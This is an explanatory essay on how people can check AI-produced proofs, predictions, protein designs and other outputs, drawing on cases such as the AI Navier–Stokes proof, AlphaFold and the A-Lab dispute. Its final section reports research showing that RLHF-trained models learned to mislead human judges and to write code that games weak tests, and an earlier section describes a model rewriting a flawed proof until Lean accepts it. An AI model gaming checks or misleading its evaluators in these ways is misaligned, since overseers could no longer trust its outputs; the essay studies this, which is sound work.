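On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, using an internal model that was still in training. For Navier–Stokes, it gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also gave the system some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

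OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group of 10,000 agents had its proof on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

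On 8 September OpenAI released the manuscript and the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that mathematicians seemed to accept the result because the code compiled as expected.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be unhurried, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. The institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and won general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

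### Does the formal theorem say what people meant?

The kernel checks a proof of whatever theorem the author typed in. That theorem is *faithful* if it matches what people meant, and a small slip can make it unfaithful. Fermat's last theorem says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so an author who writes "natural numbers" and forgets to add "positive" has written a false statement, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the Lean version of OpenAI's theorem had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, the kernel would have accepted the trivial construction in which the force itself blows up.

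To rule this out, people have to read the formal theorem and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof. This is far less work, though it still takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject. The check is easiest when other people wrote the formal statement beforehand. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge released his proof, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it. The organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib then jointly certified the statement and the proof.

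If people want to rely on the written proof, the Lean translation has to be faithful to its argument as well as its theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean code does not check the proof in OpenAI's manuscript. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it typically keeps revising the translation until Lean accepts it. This procedure does not require the system to keep the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one.

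They show this with a small example, the claim that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write the argument in Lean. This factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the product is −1 but $p(0) = 1$. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The claim was true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

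Their examples from the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript is about solving an equation whose input is a function $F$, and limits how rough the solution $N^{-1}F$ can be. The manuscript and the Lean code give different bounds:

$$\text{manuscript: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it takes into account. The manuscript therefore claims to control $m$ derivatives of the solution with four extra derivatives of the input, but the Lean code proves this only with five. The Lean code also differs from the manuscript on another estimate, used to show that the flow is unique. It proves a different bound by a different method, and Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

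They do not claim that the manuscript is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The code uses the weaker form of Lemma 8.6, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because the kernel has not checked the stronger version in the manuscript.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can require solving an arbitrarily hard mathematical problem. Like the halting objection, this argument applies to the worst cases, so it gives little reason to doubt that experts can check a short statement of a well-known problem.

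### Do people understand why it is true?

Gómez-Serrano complained to NPR that OpenAI's paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. A kernel can check a proof without these explanations, but a reader needs them to learn something from 166 pages.

Mathematicians have begun to supply the explanations themselves. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, although they introduce a new model that explains the core of the vortex more clearly. Another paper, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), studies flows with the same general features as OpenAI's and notes that the speed becomes infinite at a single point. Lei and Ren released the first part of their explanation in September, the same month as the proof, so people could understand at least some of the proof with effort.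 Because Lean has checked the proof, mathematicians can spend months studying it without worrying that they will find a fatal error.

The Riemann proof may take much longer. Alpöge chose the general approach, but says that Claude "far outpaced" him and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He warned that his summary of them might make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and said he should have cleaned it up before posting it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended him, saying that mathematicians could now start working out why the hypothesis is true.

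Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results assume it. The proof establishes those results whether or not anyone understands it. Mathematicians had also hoped for a new idea they could use elsewhere, and they will not know whether the 17 million lines contain one until someone extracts it.

### Does it matter?

The kernel would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as one of the Riemann hypothesis, so its acceptance does not show that a theorem is worth proving. For Navier–Stokes, experts disagree about how much OpenAI settled. Most leave out the outside force when they write down the problem, because they assumed it did not affect whether a blowup could occur. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* concludes that OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it.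 Some experts may see the force as a loophole. Quanta Magazine adds that a blowup has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as continuous.

On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force, which would close the loophole. However, a proof assistant makes checking easy only for people who have the complete proof, and Alpöge and Buckmaster did not release a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, nobody outside the team had been able to check the result.

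### Results that arrive by the hundred

Humans can still check some AI proofs by reading them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Nobody had disproved this in 80 years, but in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had done so using tools from algebraic number theory. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*.

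This does not work as well when the proofs come in bulk. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If refereeing one manuscript took a specialist a month, refereeing all of them would take 60 years of specialists' time. A Lean proof reduces the job to reading the theorem and its definitions, which might take a day. Even at that rate, one person would need about two years without a day off to get through them all, and would still not know which results were worth studying.

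### Could people have found these proofs?

Much of the approach to Navier–Stokes came from mathematicians who were already nearing a solution. Quanta Magazine traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed it in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and his adviser Diego Córdoba. They combined infinitely many smooth flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too irregular for the Clay problem. The remaining challenge was to make the force smooth.

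Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on this for about a year with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it hours before OpenAI's announcement, together with results on related equations, and said they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Rumours of their work had prompted OpenAI's effort.

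Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. He had kept drafts in Codex, and he says OpenAI offered to make him a co-author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Later it said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. Twenty-five Fields medallists signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians, and OpenAI set up an advisory group on how to review and publish new results.

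The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that formalising a proof does not show where its ideas came from. The agents did not need a leak to consider an outside force, since OpenAI gave them all four official versions of the problem and two of those allow such a force. But they could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what AI could have done without this human work.

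Whether people could have produced this proof depends on how much time they get. They could complete almost no serious research in 88 hours, but they would probably have found this proof in ten years. It is also unclear whether people who use AI should count, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were relying on it when they came closest. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without AI, but they had not yet found a way to make the force smooth.

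The Riemann hypothesis looks like a stronger case, but a person may have proved it at about the same time as Claude. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft days after several programs had confirmed every step of the proof Alpöge announced.

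## Predictions and designs confirmed by experiment

To find out whether a drug works, somebody has to make it and give it to people. A proof assistant cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what the drug does in the body. As with a formal check, the people who run the experiment do not need to follow the reasoning behind the drug or trust whoever proposed it. Unlike running a proof assistant, though, making and testing an unknown molecule can hurt someone.

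An experiment also establishes less than a formal proof. If a kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem holds for every case it covers, while an experiment gives a result only for the samples, property and length of time measured.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science, including Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, distinguish how people arrive at a claim (the "context of discovery") from their reasons for accepting it (the "context of justification"). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is very weak evidence for the ring, but chemists have much better reasons to accept it.

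*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. They are opaque in that researchers usually cannot work out what rule a network follows, even though they can read every number inside it. Duede argues that this opacity does no harm if the network only suggests an idea that scientists then justify by other means, but that it becomes a problem when people treat the network's output as the finding.

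Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric and algebraic properties, but had only a vague idea of what it might be. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed. Three of the geometric properties mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these to make a conjecture, found exceptions to it and revised it. They then proved the revised version without relying on the network.

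Duede's other example concerns where aftershocks occur following an earthquake. Models are scored by the probability that they rank a random place that had an aftershock above a random place that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities were relevant. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified on its own merits, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one.

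Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score using a model with only two adjustable parameters, so people could have found the pattern without deep learning. This does not weaken the improved theory, because nobody relied on the network's output as a reason to accept it.

By Duede's argument, the result needs some other justification. He gives protein folding as an example of the harder case, in which the network's output is itself the finding.

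### AlphaFold and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. Its most important test was CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994.

The organisers of CASP ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers give the competing teams only each protein's amino acid sequence. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the experimental structures. Because the structures are not public, the teams cannot adjust their methods to match them.

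The main score is the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct position, in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of the right place, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

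A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å would score 90. The organisers informally regarded predictions scoring about 90 as comparable to experimental structures.

In the 2020 contest, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. Its median was 87 on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, where the best result two years earlier had been below 60. This was very strong evidence that AlphaFold could predict the shapes of single proteins like those in the contest, but weaker evidence about proteins that change shape or work in groups.

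Later comparisons found more errors than the headline score suggests. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps calculated from X-ray data without using the predictions or the published structures. Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but some parts that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable were in the wrong place, and some large sections were at the wrong angle to each other. The median difference between a prediction and the published structure was about 1 Å, compared with 0.6 Å between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. An error of this size matters little to someone who only needs a protein's rough shape, but it can mislead someone fitting a drug into a small pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

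### When the check is also the way to produce the answer

To check a predicted structure directly, researchers make the protein, purify it, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays. They follow the same steps to determine a structure without a prediction, so a laboratory that checked every prediction this way would save little work.

A predicted protein structure may save some of the work of determining the structure by experiment. X-ray detectors record how bright each scattered ray is but lose its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. Researchers need the phases to calculate where the atoms are, and a roughly correct structure can supply a first estimate of them. The biologist Andrei Lupas and his colleagues had been unable to interpret their X-ray data for one protein for about ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction from the 2020 structure-prediction contest,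 they solved the structure in half an hour. Once the data existed, checking a good prediction was far easier than working out the structure without one.

People can also test a consequence of the prediction. If a predicted structure suggests that one amino acid holds the protein together, a biologist can replace that amino acid and see whether the protein stops working. This is often much cheaper than determining the whole structure, but the protein might stop working for another reason. In Duede's terms, the biologist has moved the prediction back into the context of discovery, where it suggests an experiment and does not have to be right.

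Most predictions never get even this much checking. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while the public archive of experimental structures held about 200,000 entries. People could have determined many of these structures one at a time, but no team could have produced 200 million. Much of AlphaFold's value therefore lies in predictions that nobody has checked individually. People trust them because AlphaFold did well on the proteins that experimenters checked, which is reasonable only to the extent that the unchecked proteins are similar.

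### The A-Lab dispute

An experiment can also fail as a check if people misread its result. In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, California, reported that an autonomous laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, from a list of 58 targets that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed the powders and heated them in furnaces. A machine then measured how each product scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target.

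In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the targets. For a compound with two metals, the calculations assumed that each metal had its own places in the crystal, but in a real sample the two are often mixed at random over the same places. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and some of the peaks that distinguish them are weak. Software that tests only for the ordered version can therefore find a good match and report a success when the sample is the known disordered version.

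Ceder's team replied that their aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and that a person could analyse the patterns to a higher standard. This is a better defence of the automation than of the 41 discoveries, because a good match between a sample and a predicted material is weak evidence for the prediction if a known material would have matched just as well.

People could evaluate these outputs, since a few specialists did so within months using the published data. But the A-Lab had reported more than two compounds a day, and its analysis software was not good enough to analyze them at that rate. Automating the experiment is of limited use if people still have to spend weeks interpreting the results.

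The dispute was also about whether the materials were new, which no measurement of a sample can show. Checking this requires a search of earlier work, which is as open-ended as a search for plagiarism.

### An enzyme system with no known function

Another dispute about novelty began in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system "autonomously". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. It includes a stretch of DNA in which the same short sequence repeats at intervals.

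Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20. The instructions did not mention repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One agent read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text, noticed a repeating pattern, measured the gaps, searched the literature and wrote a report for the scientists. The scientists named the system ART, which consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene and between 3 and 21 repeats. Biologists already knew the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to novelty is based on the repeats and the neighbouring gene.

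Experiments then showed that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNA molecules. Measurements already published by another team supported this finding. In one virus that infects staphylococcus bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA fifteen minutes after infection. This is good evidence that the repeats are real and active, but it does not show what they do. SMARTmania notes that the team had not even shown that the enzyme works. The gaps between the repeats are also several times longer than in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing.

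Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (the story also appears as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Nobody had yet done an experiment that could confirm the suspected mechanism.

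Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same published measurements. These findings were not in print, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude.

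Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access them. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished research.

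*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites records of the agents' work as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA. Such records can show what an agent did during the 21 hours, but they are much weaker evidence about what the model had learned in training or how much the scientists' own knowledge shaped the search.

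Mestre's complaint is about how the discovery was made. Even if he is entirely right, measurements still show that the repeats produce short RNAs. But his account matters a lot to whether Claude did something that people could not. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, so even its own claim is about speed. If the Copenhagen group made the discovery first, people had already done it, although Mestre says he used Claude extensively in his research.

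### Proteins that bind and drugs that work

Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body and blocking it, so scientists often start by looking for a protein that binds tightly to the target. Naughton writes in *How to Design Antibodies* that scientists used to screen billions of candidate antibodies in the laboratory to find a handful of good ones. With AI design tools, they can often find a suitable binder after a few dozen attempts. Laboratories could already recognise a good binder, and AI gave them far better candidates to test.

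The strength of binding depends on the dissociation constant, $K_d$. If $c$ is the concentration of free binder, then

$$\text{share of the target with binder attached} = \frac{c}{c + K_d}$$

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a $K_d$ of 5 nanomolar occupies 67% of the target, while one with a $K_d$ of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. Researchers often count any design with a $K_d$ below 1,000 nanomolar as a success, though Naughton thinks such weak binding would probably be useless in a medicine. A success rate therefore means little unless you know the threshold.

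IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* describes an August 2026 test in which Claude designed 1,320 proteins using existing design tools and a protocol written by experts. Of these, 354 (27%) bound to their intended targets. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and its best designs bound more tightly than the winners of five of six earlier competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, the company that led the work and made the measurements. Anthropic said that "Protein binders are not drugs", and the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli said that the binding was weak for proteins of this kind and that existing antibodies could often do the same job.

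In October, Anthropic and Citrini Research, an investment research firm with no scientists on its staff, reported a test in which Claude designed proteins against scorpion toxins. Claude generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours, and two outside laboratories tested 211 of them. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı* reports that a design passed only if both laboratories got similar results, it bound its target strongly enough, and it did not also bind to an unrelated human protein.

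| Designs | Tested | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one toxin | 60 | 11 | 18% |
| Aimed at several toxins | 151 | 6 | 4% |
| All | 211 | 17 | 8% |

The experiment found 17 successful designs, but none bound to more than one toxin, so the attempt to make a protein that works against several failed. The results provide very little evidence about the other 318,273 designs, since Claude chose most of the 211 tested designs because they looked best on a computer.

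Citrini's account of the project spread widely as the story of an AI-designed antidote. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó* (2026) points out that nobody had tested, in cells or in animals, whether any of the proteins stops a toxin from working. The best one competed for its target with an antibody that protects mice, which is promising. But Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, an antibody specialist at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding a good binder for such toxins is relatively easy and turning it into a medicine is the hard part.

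Chemistry World's *Designer proteins to treat deadly snake bites could save thousands of lives* reported in January 2025 on proteins that David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its partners had designed with AI tools. Some snake toxins damage cells directly. The researchers suspected that such a toxin might still do this with a protein attached to its side, so they designed one to cover its tip. They also injected mice with a cobra toxin and gave them a designed protein up to 30 minutes later. Timothy Jenkins, one of the researchers, said that small amounts of the protein completely neutralised the toxin. This is much better evidence for a treatment than binding alone, though a mouse injected with one purified toxin is very different from a person bitten by a cobra.

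Tests in patients take far longer. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. These groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The trial was also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer, because patients typically survive for several years after diagnosis.

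## Outputs that humans cannot assess

An experiment helps only if people have the resources to run it, know what to measure and get the result in time to use it. Checking can fail because there is too much to check, the checkers do not know what to look for, the result comes too late or never, the AI has learned to win approval, or the output changes the people who judge it. People could often have judged the output with more time or money, so for each failure it matters whether the check was impossible or just impractical.

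### Before use, after use or never

Economists have studied the same problem among buyers. *Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) separates qualities that buyers can judge before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) adds qualities that are expensive to judge even after use. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

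| Quality | When people can judge it | In a purchase | In an AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Before use | The style of a dress | Whether a formal proof is valid |
| Experience | After use | The taste of tinned tuna | Whether a designed protein binds its target |
| Credence | Never, or only at great cost | Whether the appendix had to come out | Whether a national plan was better than the alternatives |

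These categories depend partly on how much people will pay to check. A patient who pays a pathologist to examine the appendix can find out whether it was diseased. Darby and Karni wanted to explain fraud, which is easiest when the same seller diagnoses the problem and supplies the remedy. A garage can charge for a repair that the car did not need, because the customer sees only that the car runs. An AI system that diagnoses a company's problems and then writes the recovery plan is in a similar position.

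### A chess engine's move

The best chess programs are far stronger than any person, so a grandmaster who thinks a program's move is a mistake is probably wrong. People cannot reliably judge the program's moves by looking at them, but anyone can count how many games it wins.

Suppose a new version of a program plays an old one, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The standard deviation of a single result is at most 0.5, so after $n$ games the standard error of the average is at most

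$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 400 games this is 0.025. If the new version averages 0.55, it is at least two standard errors above an even score, which is good evidence that it is stronger. Someone who does not know how to castle could do the counting. To judge a single move, they could have the program play several hundred games from the position after that move and several hundred from the position after the grandmaster's choice. (This shows which move is better for the program. A person might play the better move and then lose because they cannot find the right continuation.)

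People can evaluate a game-playing program by counting its wins because a game, unlike a hundred-year national plan, has an exact definition of winning, does almost no harm if lost, and can be played again.

Even in a game, a record of wins covers only the positions that came up. KataGo, a program that plays Go, had an excellent record against people. Researchers then trained another program to look for its weaknesses, and in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine used a strategy that program had found to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. KataGo's record was good evidence about ordinary games, but not about games in which the opponent deliberately exploits a weakness.

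### Too much to check

When there are too many outputs to check, people can check a random sample. If 1% of a system's outputs are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of the faulty ones is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, and checking it takes the same work whether the system produced ten thousand outputs or ten million.

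A sample is less useful when a single fault can do great harm, since a fault rate of even 0.1% among ten million items means 10,000 faults. Sampling also requires someone with the time to check each sampled item. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied text conversations in which AI systems argued for a policy. In a typical conversation of around 14 minutes, an AI system made about 37 checkable claims, or one roughly every 23 seconds. A participant could not check these claims while keeping up with the conversation, though researchers could check them afterwards.

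### Not knowing what to look for

John Wentworth, who raised the halting objection, thinks people have trouble judging most of the things they own. He says that if he researched a random object in his home in depth, such as a keyboard or a water bottle, he would usually find an unnoticed fault worth paying to fix. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle without noticing, and when his neck hurts later, he has to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not notice.

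Others replied that it is much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth accepts that some properties are easy to check, but says these usually leave out something important. He argues that if people's survival depends on an AI system having even one property that is hard to check, they cannot safely leave the work of aligning that system to AI.

His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the room through gaps elsewhere. A second hose avoids the problem by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. A buyer standing in front of a one-hose machine feels the cold air and does not notice the warm air coming in under the door. The official American efficiency rating also largely left out this effect. According to Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022), 80%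 of the rating came from conditions with outdoor air only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than indoor air, so the incoming air did little harm.

Wentworth tested this by attaching a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and hanging thermometers around the room. He predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%, and most likely by about 100%. Paul Christiano predicted 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

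The measure was poor. Even with the machine off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth then compared the room's temperature in each test with its temperature when the machine was off. By this measure, with the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. He chose this comparison after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence. The result also depends on how he allows for changes in the outdoor temperature. Subtracting 13.1°F from the original differences between indoor and outdoor temperature gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, which makes two hoses about 1.6 times as effective as one, rather than twice as effective.

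An engineer objected that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F (19°C) on a hot day, which is what people buy it for, and that shops sell both kinds. Buyers can also learn about the fault, and so assess the product, by reading a review. *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review*, on the product-testing website RTINGS, says the one-hose design hurts performance and efficiency but makes the machine more compact. Wentworth's own test supports his view better than the product does, because he knew about the fault and still chose a measure that mostly missed it.

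Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the thirteenth century reading the design of an air conditioner. A modern buyer can rely on an expert's review, but nobody alive then could have written one. Hiring every scholar in Europe would not have helped until one of them discovered the physics. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI system would often leave people in this position, because it would search among options that people do not consider.

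### Results that come too late or never

Food companies began to sell hydrogenated vegetable oil in the early twentieth century. It was cheap and kept well, but it contained trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Strong evidence of this did not appear until the 1990s. A cook could judge the taste the same day, but researchers needed health records from many people over many years to assess the risk.

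When results are slow to appear, people often measure something that changes sooner. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Doctors could have learned this earlier by running the trial before the drugs came into wide use.

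For some questions, the result needed to check an answer never becomes available. When a country adopts a pension plan, people can observe what happens under that plan, but not what would have happened over the same decades under a different one. More money does not remove this limit. Comparing many countries with different plans can help, though the countries will also differ in other ways.

People also cannot judge a single probability forecast by its outcome. If an AI system gives an event a 10% chance, neither outcome shows that the figure was wrong. If the system makes 1,000 such forecasts, about 100 of the events should happen, so people can judge it over many forecasts, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to build up a record.

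### Producers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that get higher predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both.

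Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems of each kind. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues checked the verdicts on passages against answers from readers who had no time limit, and the verdicts on programs against a much larger set of tests.

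| Task | Wrong outputs that people approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of these experiments. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The model learned to write tangled code that often passed the few tests the students thought of but failed the larger set.

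The three-minute limit made the readers' job very hard, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people with no time limit, so people could not assess these outputs in three minutes but could with more time.

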